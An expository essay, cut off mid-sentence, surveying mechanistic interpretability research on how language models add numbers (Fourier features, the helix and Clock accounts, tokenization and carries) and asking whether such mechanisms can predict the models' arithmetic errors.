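# Arithmetic mechanisms in language models as predictors of their errors

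## What would it mean for a mechanism to predict an arithmetic error?

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They learn to add and compare numbers in the process, although nobody programs an addition procedure into them, and they get some sums wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes by examining the numbers inside it. They have often studied addition because the task is simple and the answers are easy to check, and they have published several accounts of how pretrained models do it. These accounts involve periodic signals, a helix-shaped number code, many rules of thumb, separate circuits for separate digits, a one-column lookahead for carries, and a noisy carry signal.

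Much of the evidence for these accounts comes from sums that the models got right. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) both restricted their intervention experiments to prompts that the model answered correctly, to reduce noise. That is sensible for studying how a model reaches a correct answer. It is a separate question whether someone who knew the mechanism, but had never seen the model's mistakes, could predict which sums it would get wrong.

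### From "36+59=" to an answer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single digit or a short run of digits. In a model with one token for each small number, "36+59=" arrives as four tokens: 36, the plus sign, 59 and the equals sign. The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and from then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's notation,

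$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m_i^l$ is what the MLP part adds.

Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the equals sign can take in information about the 36 and the 59. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one position. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the response. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the preferred answer. A wrong answer means that the token for some other number has a higher logit than the token for 95.

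In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers then raise the logit of the right answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024, processes "36+59=" along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum as "near 92", while the other uses only the last digits to determine that it "ends in 5". Together these give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

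When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the two paths. So a model's own explanation is poor evidence about its mechanism. But the two paths do suggest a kind of mistake. If the rough estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten.

### Number tokens and carries

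Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Llama 3.1-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has one for every number up to 361. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models as using one token per digit, and newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models as using tokens of one to three digits. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with any one or two leftover digits at the end, and token counts for Claude Opus 4.1 fit the same scheme. The paper also reports strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 take digits one at a time.

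The way numbers are split into tokens changes the task a model has to learn. As *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out, a model with three-digit tokens must produce the whole answer to 347 + 231 in one forward pass (one run through its layers), whereas a model with single-digit tokens needs to produce only the next digit. Grouping digits from the left can also misalign the answer with the operands. In 567 + 678 = 1245, each operand is one token, but the answer splits into 124 and 5. *Tokenization counts* (2024) showed experimentally that left-to-right grouping produces stereotyped errors compared with right-to-left grouping.

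Carries are hard for a different reason. School addition runs from right to left, and models write from left to right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, set the procedure out as follows. For column $i$, counting from the units column as 0, let $t_i$ be the column sum (the operands' digits added together) and $c_i$ the carry coming in from the right. Then the digit to write and the carry to pass on are

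$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

To add 147 and 255 by hand, we start with the units, which sum to 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens sum to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds sum to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 402. A model that writes one digit at a time from left to right has to produce the 4 first, and the 4 depends on whether the units column carries.

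The carry into a column often depends only on nearby columns. With two operands, a column sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, and a column sum of 10 or more always does. A column sum of exactly 9, which two random digits produce one time in ten, carries only if the column to its right does. But several columns in a row can sum to 9. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999 and 4444 + 5556 is 10000, so changing the last digit of one operand by one changes every digit of the answer, including the first. Ordinary text writes the most significant digit first, but training exercises sometimes reverse the digits to avoid this problem. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) explains that reversing them makes carrying run in the same direction as writing.

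### Tools for looking inside

Four methods recur in the research on arithmetic.

Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects the model's answer. A researcher runs the model on "36+59=", stores the vector at some layer and position, then inserts it while the model processes "21+59=". If the logit for 95 goes up, the vector carries information the model uses for the sum.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, to see what the model can no longer do. Nikankin and colleagues set the outputs of everything in Llama3-8B except a small arithmetic circuit to their averages, and the circuit alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance. They measured performance by the logit of the correct answer on prompts the model already got right, so the 96% isn't direct evidence about the model's errors.

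A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the tens digit of the answer, from the model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a probe can succeed on information that has no causal connection to the output. A good probe therefore suggests where to look, but researchers need an intervention such as patching to confirm that the model uses what the probe found.

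The logit lens takes the matrix that turns the final vector into logits and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. This shows which answers would get the highest logits at that layer. It doesn't account for what later layers do with the vector.

### Size, location and rate

An account of a model's arithmetic can predict some features of its errors correctly and others wrongly or not at all. In the two-path description of Claude 3.5 Haiku, if the path that computes the last digit is reliable and the path that estimates the rough size of the sum is not, wrong answers should be off by a multiple of ten. But the description doesn't predict which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 the model will get wrong.

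Error location means which operand combinations fail. Under the one-digit lookahead account, a model checks only the next column. It should therefore have trouble with the first digit of 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9 and the carry depends on the units, but not with the first digit of 147 + 293, where the tens add up to 13.

A mechanism might also predict the error rate, meaning the share of sums of a given kind that fail. Bie and colleagues propose a one-parameter model of this rate, in which a language model slips with probability $p$ at each column whose sum is 9 or 10, independently of the other columns. A sum with $n$ such columns then comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 2% (an invented figure), a sum with 15 such columns would come out right about 74% of the time. A formula like this could match the overall error rate perfectly and still give no way to predict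 which of two sums with the same $n$ will fail. Accounts that attribute errors to chance inside the network may have a similar limit. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes mistakes to internal noise that pushes a continuous carry signal over a threshold. On such a view, a mechanism could at most give a probability of failure for each sum.

Success on one of these counts is therefore weak evidence of success on the others. For example, a researcher who finds that a model's wrong answers are nearly always off by a multiple of ten has learned something about the mechanism, but still can't tell a user which sums the model will get wrong.

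### Before or after seeing the mistakes

It also matters whether researchers saw the errors before or after they built the account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science. They separate the probability under an explanation $E$ of the data used to construct it, $P(x_T \mid E)$, from the probability under $E$ of data that was not available then, $P(x_I \mid E)$. They call success on the old data "mundane" and success on the new data "novel". They further divide novel success by whether the new data is of the same sort as the old or consists of observations that researchers seek out to try to break the explanation.

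Applied to arithmetic errors, this gives three grades of evidence.

A post hoc explanation is made after seeing the errors. For example, someone notices that many of a model's wrong answers involve a column sum of 9, and explains why the mechanism would have trouble there. The explanation may be true, but a list of a couple of thousand mistakes contains many patterns, and a person who looks at the list first will probably find one that suits the mechanism they already believe in. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) give another reason for caution, because several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour of a network, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. If incompatible accounts all fit what a model has been doing, we can't use that fit to choose between them. A useful check, from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is to ask how easily one could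 have adjusted the explanation if the data had come out differently. "Two signals interfered" does badly on this check because it would fit almost any wrong answer.

In a held-out test, the researcher fits the account to some of the sums and scores it on the rest. This guards against patterns that hold only by chance in the sums used for fitting. It does not show that the mechanism produces the errors, because a rule learned without using the network's internals could pass the same test. It also does not show whether the account holds for other operand ranges or prompt wordings, because both sets of sums share the same ones.

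An advance prediction specifies which inputs a model will get wrong, or what its wrong answers will be, before anyone runs the model on those inputs. Such a prediction is most valuable when the mechanism implies something that earlier errors don't obviously suggest, for example about sums with more operands or longer numbers. Sharkey and colleagues hold interpretability in general to roughly this standard. They say a hypothesis should be validated by checking whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour, and they list predicting unusual failures as one test. They also complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

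### Why a baseline is needed

Even a prediction made in advance can look better than it is. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% of them right. A forecast that GPT-J never fails would therefore be correct for 80.5% of the sums without identifying any of the 1,950 errors.

Suppose a researcher uses an account of how the model adds to flag 1,000 of these sums as likely failures, and 600 of them do fail. These two figures are made up for illustration, but the totals are from GPT-J.

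| | GPT-J fails | GPT-J succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,350 | 7,650 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,950 | 8,050 | 10,000 |

The precision of the forecast, meaning the share of flagged sums that really fail, is 60%. That is about three times the 19.5% failure rate expected if sums were flagged at random. But the forecast finds only 600 of the 1,950 failures, or 31%, and 15% of the sums it passes as safe still go wrong. It classifies 82.5% of all sums correctly, two points more than a forecast that GPT-J never fails. Reporting only one of these numbers could make the same forecast seem impressive or worthless.

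The base rate of errors also limits precision. Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0% of the same sums right, which leaves 200 failures. For that model, a list of 1,000 flagged sums could therefore have a precision of at most 20%, however good the mechanistic account used to flag them.

Random selection is also a weak baseline. A fairer one would be a rule that doesn't require examining the network's internals, such as "flag every sum that needs a carry" or "flag the sums with the largest operands". If such a rule finds as many errors as the mechanism does, knowing the mechanism hasn't improved the prediction, though it may explain other things. Sharkey and colleagues report the criticism that interpretability research has often omitted such comparisons.

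### Trusting a model on inputs nobody tested

This strictness matters because people sometimes offer a known mechanism as grounds for trusting a model where nobody has tested it. The argument has some force. As Sharkey and colleagues note, a finite set of tests can't fully capture how a model behaves in unforeseen circumstances, and understanding its internals might fill the gap. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", and perhaps one day as part of a safety case, a positive argument that a system is safe to use. They add that the analysis has to hold on inputs unlike those researchers used to develop it. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), much of this work assumes that understanding a model's mechanisms makes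 it safer, and that assumption is largely untested.

Addition is an easy place to test one part of that assumption. The right answers are known, a researcher can run every sum in a given range, and several groups have already described the mechanism in detail. If researchers can't use those descriptions to predict where a model will fail at adding two-digit numbers, that counts against relying on similar descriptions for something like deception, where nobody can list every input and its correct answer. Success on addition would be weaker evidence in favor of relying on them, because addition is much simpler than deception.

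## How do Fourier features produce a sum, and what errors do they imply?

Some properties of whole numbers repeat as we count upwards. Parity (whether a number is odd or even) repeats every 2 numbers, and the last digit repeats every 10. A Fourier feature is a part of a model's representation of a number that likewise repeats at a fixed interval, called its period. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, argued that pretrained models add by combining short-period features, which determine the last digit of the answer, with long-period features, which give its rough size.

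Most of the experiments used GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned (trained further) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". GPT-2-XL has a single token for every number up to 520, so each operand and answer is one token. After fine-tuning, the model answered 99.74% of 3,420 held-out sums correctly and got about nine wrong.

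### Waves over the possible answers

At the end of the question, the model assigns a logit to each of the 521 possible answers from 0 to 520. Plotting these logits against the answers gives a jagged curve. A Fourier transform splits this curve into sine and cosine waves with different periods and measures the strength of each. Zhou and colleagues number the waves so that wave $k$ has period $520/k$. Wave 1 has one peak over the whole range, wave 52 peaks at every tenth number, and wave 260 peaks at every second number. They call waves numbered below 50 low-frequency and the rest high-frequency, which puts the boundary at a period of 10.4.

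Because the layers' outputs add up, the same analysis works for each attention or MLP layer separately. In the last 15 layers, the strongest high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (A wave that repeats every 2.5 also repeats every 5, so on whole numbers it helps fix the remainder after division by 5.) The MLPs also contributed strong low-frequency waves, but the attention layers did not. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 favored numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by 5 and by 10.

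Zhou and colleagues call the role of the low-frequency waves approximation and that of the high-frequency waves classification. To test a single wave, they removed all the others from every layer's output. With only the period-2 wave left, the model's answer had the right parity 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave left, the model's answer was wrong more than 96% of the time, but the wrong answers formed a bell curve around the right one. A wave that long is almost flat near its peak, so the model can use it to get close to 108 but needs the short waves to pick out 108 itself. One sentence in the first version of the paper swaps these roles, but the experiments in both versions support the assignment described here.

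### The nearest rivals to 108

A simplified example shows what kind of mistake such a scheme should produce. Suppose the logit of each candidate answer $n$ to 15 + 93 is the sum of four equally strong cosines, all with a peak at 108:

$$s(n) = \cos\frac{2\pi(n-108)}{2} + \cos\frac{2\pi(n-108)}{5} + \cos\frac{2\pi(n-108)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(n-108)}{520}.$$

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
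|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 4.000 |
| 98 or 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 3.993 |
| 88 or 128 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.971 | 3.971 |
| 106 or 110 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 107 or 109 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 1.000 | 1.118 |

The next-highest scores after 108 belong to 98 and 118, which are only 0.007 lower. No candidate that ends in a digit other than 8 scores above 1.5. The short waves therefore clearly rule out 109, but the model needs the long wave to rule out 118.

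If the model puts the peak of the long wave slightly off, at 114, then 118 has a higher sum than 108 because it is nearer to the peak. Any misplacement of more than 5 has this effect, and the resulting error is always a multiple of ten, as with a bad rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths. If instead the period-2 wave peaks on the odd numbers, 107 and 109 tie for the highest sum, at 3.118, and the answer is off by one.

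Unlike the waves in this example, those in GPT-2-XL have different strengths, and several have low frequencies, so the true margin between 108 and 118 need not be close to 0.007. For this sum, Zhou and colleagues found that the five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to rank 108 first. The example also gives 98 and 118 exactly the same score, so it doesn't favor errors that are too low over errors that are too high.

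### Removing waves from a working model

The causal evidence comes from filtering. Let $x$ be the output of an attention or MLP layer, $W^U$ the matrix that turns vectors into logits, $F$ the Fourier transform and $B$ a matrix that selects the waves to remove. The filter replaces $x$ with the solution $y$ of

$$\min_y \|x-y\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B F W^U y = 0.$$

The filter finds the vector closest to the original whose contribution to the logits contains none of the unwanted waves. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and measured the model's accuracy on the 3,420 test sums.

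| Filtered layers | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Without any filter, accuracy was 99.74%. The model evidently relies on its MLPs for the rough size of the answer and mostly on attention for the remainder. The MLPs also seem to hold a partial backup of the high frequencies, since removing these from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than two points when attention still has them, but by about 51 points when attention has already lost them.

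The wrong answers changed as the account implies. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs produced errors that were multiples of ten, such as 10, 50 and 100, so the last digit stayed correct. Every error was smaller than 6 when high frequencies were removed from attention instead.

This is good evidence about error size, because breaking each of the mechanism's two parts produced a different kind of mistake. Some of the result follows from the filter itself, since a model that has lost most of its long waves has to choose between 98, 108 and 118 using short waves that are equally high at all three. But before the experiment, it was unclear whether GPT-2-XL depended on periods of 2, 5 and 10, and whether the rest of the network would make up for the loss. A bigger limitation is that these errors come from a deliberately damaged model. They show what a mistake would look like if the long waves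 failed, but we would need separate evidence that the long waves are what fails when an intact model gets a sum wrong.

A more natural comparison is a model that never learned the high-frequency waves. Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on the same sums from random weights, without pretraining on text. It reached 94.44% accuracy, making about 190 mistakes on the test set. They found no high-frequency waves in its number tokens or logits. All of its answers were within 2 of the right one, and many were off by exactly one, as we'd expect from a model that can only approximate. In a related experiment, the much smaller GPT-2-small got 53.95% when trained from scratch. It got 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it frozen number embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for its number tokens) from a pretrained model.

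### Errors that are multiples of ten

Zhou and colleagues then tested five models they hadn't fine-tuned, and most of each model's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten. The share was 93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model. Both got four worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the share was 100% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for Google's PaLM-2. If wrong answers were off by a random amount, we'd expect about 10%.

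These percentages are hard to interpret, because neither the paper nor the slides from its conference talk give the number of errors they are based on, or the accuracy of any of the five models. This matters most for the two perfect scores. If GPT-4 made only three errors, a true share as low as 37% would still produce three out of three about one time in twenty. With thirty errors, the true share would have to be about 90% or more for a perfect score to be that likely. The sums are easy and GPT-4 was a strong model for its time, so it quite possibly made very few errors.

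It is also unclear whether Zhou and colleagues found the error pattern or the mechanism first. In their slides, they open with these shares as an unusual pattern and then look inside a model for the reason. In the paper, they present the same figures last, as a sign that larger models also use Fourier features. They couldn't inspect the activations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, so they inferred the mechanism in those models from the errors and presented it as a hypothesis. I would count the match as a post hoc explanation, though a better one than most, because they worked out the details of the mechanism on a model that made about nine mistakes and so can't have tuned those details to fit GPT-4's errors.

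Other mechanisms would also produce errors that are multiples of ten. A model that computes each digit separately makes such an error whenever it gets only the tens or hundreds digit wrong, and the helix account explains GPT-J's errors of plus or minus ten differently. So the shares are consistent with the Fourier account but don't distinguish it from the others. The 27% of Phi-2's errors that aren't multiples of ten are also compatible with the Fourier account, since the short waves might fail too, but the account doesn't predict how often that should happen.

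### How far the mechanism generalizes

Later work has found periodic number codes in many language models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

But a strong wave in the embeddings is weaker evidence than it seems. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as the 2024 paper, reports spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could read the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings no better than chance.

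The mathematics behind this is short. Sort the $N$ number embeddings into $T$ groups by their remainder after division by $T$. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$, $\mu$ the overall average, and $\Phi_T$ the total strength of the waves that repeat every $T$ numbers. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

A spike at period 10 means that the average representation of numbers ending in 8 differs from the average for numbers ending in 9. It doesn't measure how widely individual numbers scatter around those averages. If they scatter enough, the groups overlap and no linear readout can separate them. Fu and colleagues call it unreliable to infer learned structure from spectra, and they name the 2024 paper among those that did so. Spectra can also miss a component that matters. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the period-2 component in GPT-J when they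 analyzed 360 numbers but not 361, probably because a Fourier transform over an odd number of points has no wave with a period of exactly 2.

This criticism weakens the case for GPT-J and Phi-2, where the 2024 evidence consisted of spectra and error sizes, but it doesn't apply to the filtering experiments, which changed the model and measured the effect. However, Fu and colleagues also found that probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from pretrained language models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. So the usable kind of periodic code seems to be common in pretrained models.

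They also suggest a possible reason why GPT-2-XL trained from scratch never developed one. When every answer is a single token, a model can learn addition without computing a remainder, and the codes their own models learned on such sums varied with the optimizer and the random seed. On longer sums, a model that writes three digits per token has to apply the column rule of school addition to each token of the answer, taking remainders after division by 1000 instead of 10. Models trained on these longer sums all developed the same periods.

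*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best causal evidence from a newer model, Llama 3.1-8B. The researchers found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and a group of 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP that compute the sum, with separate clusters for separate periods. In this model, an MLP therefore does the periodic computation that Zhou and colleagues had attributed mostly to attention in GPT-2-XL. The model uses the same neurons to answer questions such as "what is six months after August?", where it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers could shift the answer to a different month by changing the waves, but they had to make the new waves ten times as strong as the originals.

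When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model raised the probability of both 14 and 114. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so waves with these periods have the same values at 14 and 114, just as the three short waves in the cosine example do at 108 and 118. They describe the increase for 114 as surprising, and suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place when it works with months. The Fourier account would have predicted this increase if someone had applied it beforehand.

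The other finding is evidence against using the account to predict errors. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October (10 + 20 = 30), the internal sum was still correct in 63% of the interventions. In those cases the model failed when converting the sum to a month, so nobody could have predicted the error from the addition mechanism alone.

Štefánik and colleagues took problems that three models had answered wrongly and pushed the models' internal activations towards the periodic code for the right answer. At the best layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors, which suggests that a distorted code is part of the cause. The method can't be used to detect errors because it requires knowing the right answer.

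Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications. In the 3,542 cases where Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random wrong digit. We'd expect roughly this if a period-2 feature survived while the others failed, and Bolton and colleagues suggest something similar. They proposed this after seeing the pattern, though, and haven't yet looked for the feature inside the model. The effect was also much weaker in two other Qwen models (69.5% and 67.9%) and absent in Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. If nearly every language model has periodic number codes, those codes alone can't explain a pattern that is strong in only one of the five models.

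### Which sums should fail?

In the cosine example, a candidate's score depends only on its distance from the correct answer. The scores for 54 + 54 are therefore the same as those for 15 + 93, and the scores for 120 + 37 are the same set shifted along the number line. Every sum is equally hard under this formula, which has no term for carries or operand size. Yet Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B all did worse on larger operands. So the account as Zhou and colleagues gave it does not predict which sums a model will get wrong.

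The Fourier account could predict errors with an extra assumption, for example that a model encodes some numbers badly and fails on sums that contain them. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They trained a probe to read a number's value from its embedding, assuming that embeddings follow a wave pattern. The probe was almost always right on numbers left out of its training, and the few it misread are the ones that break the pattern. This list of suspect numbers doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic errors, because the probe never saw any sums.

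The researchers then ran the models on every addition of two numbers from 1 to 499 and counted how many of the errors involved a suspect number. The share was between 21% and 41% in three OLMo 2 models and between 1% and 8% in three Llama 3 models. These figures mean little unless we know how many of all the sums contain a suspect number. For example, if a tenth of all numbers were suspect, 19% of all pairs would contain at least one.

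In a later experiment on Llama 3 1B, Kadlčík and colleagues list the misread numbers as 0, 4, 977 and 999, of which only 4 falls in the range used for addition. It is an operand in 997 of the 249,001 pairs, or 0.4%. If the error count is based on the same list, those pairs account for 4.6% of the errors. The model's overall error rate was 2.58%, so on that assumption about 30% of the sums with 4 as an operand failed, against about 2.5% of the others. The misreading of 4 therefore helps predict where errors occur, but only for a small share of them. Predicting an error for every sum with 4 as an operand would be right about 30% of the time and would miss more than 95% of the errors. We also can't tell whether sums with other one-digit numbers fail just as often.

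The same calculation for subtraction gives the opposite result. The operands go up to 999, so three of the four suspect numbers can occur. They appear in 0.60% of the pairs but only 0.39% of the errors, a smaller share than if the errors were random.

Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers to fit the wave pattern. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions that involved those numbers, as operands or answers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. So the bad embeddings caused some of the errors, but most had another cause.

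OLMo 2 32B is the most awkward case. Its number embeddings barely show the wave pattern and the probe decodes them poorly, yet the model gets only about one addition in 2,000 wrong. Flagging sums because their numbers are poorly encoded would raise false alarms about one of the most accurate models in the study.

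## How does the helix account add two numbers, and does it explain the mistakes?

In the Fourier account, the waves over the possible answers look the same for every sum except for where they peak. Kantamneni and Tegmark start earlier, with how a model represents each operand, and follow the computation through the layers to the answer. They also had 1,950 wrong answers from GPT-J to study, far more than the handful from the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

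### Four dials and a ruler

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the position along the first of these directions rose almost linearly with the number. This position jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, so they used only operands below 100.

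To capture both the waves and the line, they model the residual stream at the token for a number $a$, just before layer $l$, as

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a hand on a dial that goes round once every $T$ numbers. The first entry, $a$ itself, works like a ruler. $C$ is a matrix, fitted by linear regression, that gives each of the nine entries its own direction in the residual stream. With one dial and the ruler, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, climbing as they go round. With four dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because that wave was strong and partly because we write numbers in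 base 10.

In this code, adding two numbers means adding their angles on each dial and their positions on the ruler. For 36 + 59:

| | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 129.6° | 36 |
| 59 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 212.4° | 59 |
| Total, less full turns | 180° | 0° | 180° | 342° | 95 |

The totals are the angles for 95. The procedure has no carry step because the period-100 dial represents the whole number 36, not just its tens digit.

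### Does GPT-J use the helix?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by activation patching. They took the helix fitted to the first operand, $a$, of one sum, patched it into a sum with a different first operand, and measured how much the logit of the first sum's answer rose. For comparison, they also patched in the actual activation vector, the helix's circular components without its linear one, the top nine PCA directions, and a ninth-degree polynomial in $a$. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

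| Task | Real vector | Helix | Dials only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

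For addition, patching in the helix had 86% of the effect of patching in the real vector, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding baseline because it can use whichever nine directions best suit the data, while the helix has to follow a fixed formula. The result also held when the helix was fitted to 80% of the numbers and patched in for the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

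The helix does worse than PCA on three of the other tasks. GPT-J's representation of numbers therefore probably contains something that the helix formula lacks, although the model seems to make little use of it when it adds.

### The Clock algorithm, layer by layer

The idea of adding by turning dials comes from earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on tiny one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, and other researchers later named it the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, uses a version of it:

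1. GPT-J represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert this helix into logits for the answer.

Patching results support the division of labor. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark class eleven of these as carrying the operands' helices, five as writing the $a+b$ helix to the logits, and four as doing some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the effect of patching all of them. Those in layers 14 to 18 influence the answer mostly through later layers, and their outputs look more and more like a helix for $a+b$. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affect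 the logits more directly. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for $a+b$ describes the last token's vector better than 27 PCA directions do.

They then went down to single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587 of them) were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly with all the others set to their averages. For each of these neurons, they fitted the input it receives on the sum $a+b$ with

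$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right) \right],$$

which has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of the accuracy it had with the real ones.

Retaining 75% of the accuracy is impressive for one formula describing several thousand neurons, but the formula is less useful for predicting errors because it introduces many of its own. If the fitted neurons failed on the same sums as GPT-J, with the same wrong answers, that would be strong evidence that the helix account captures the source of the errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark report how often the fitted version succeeds but don't compare its failures with GPT-J's.

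### How does the helix for a+b come about?

The third step is the one that does the adding, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find out how it works. Adding the vectors for two angles doesn't give the vector for their total. For that, a model needs something like

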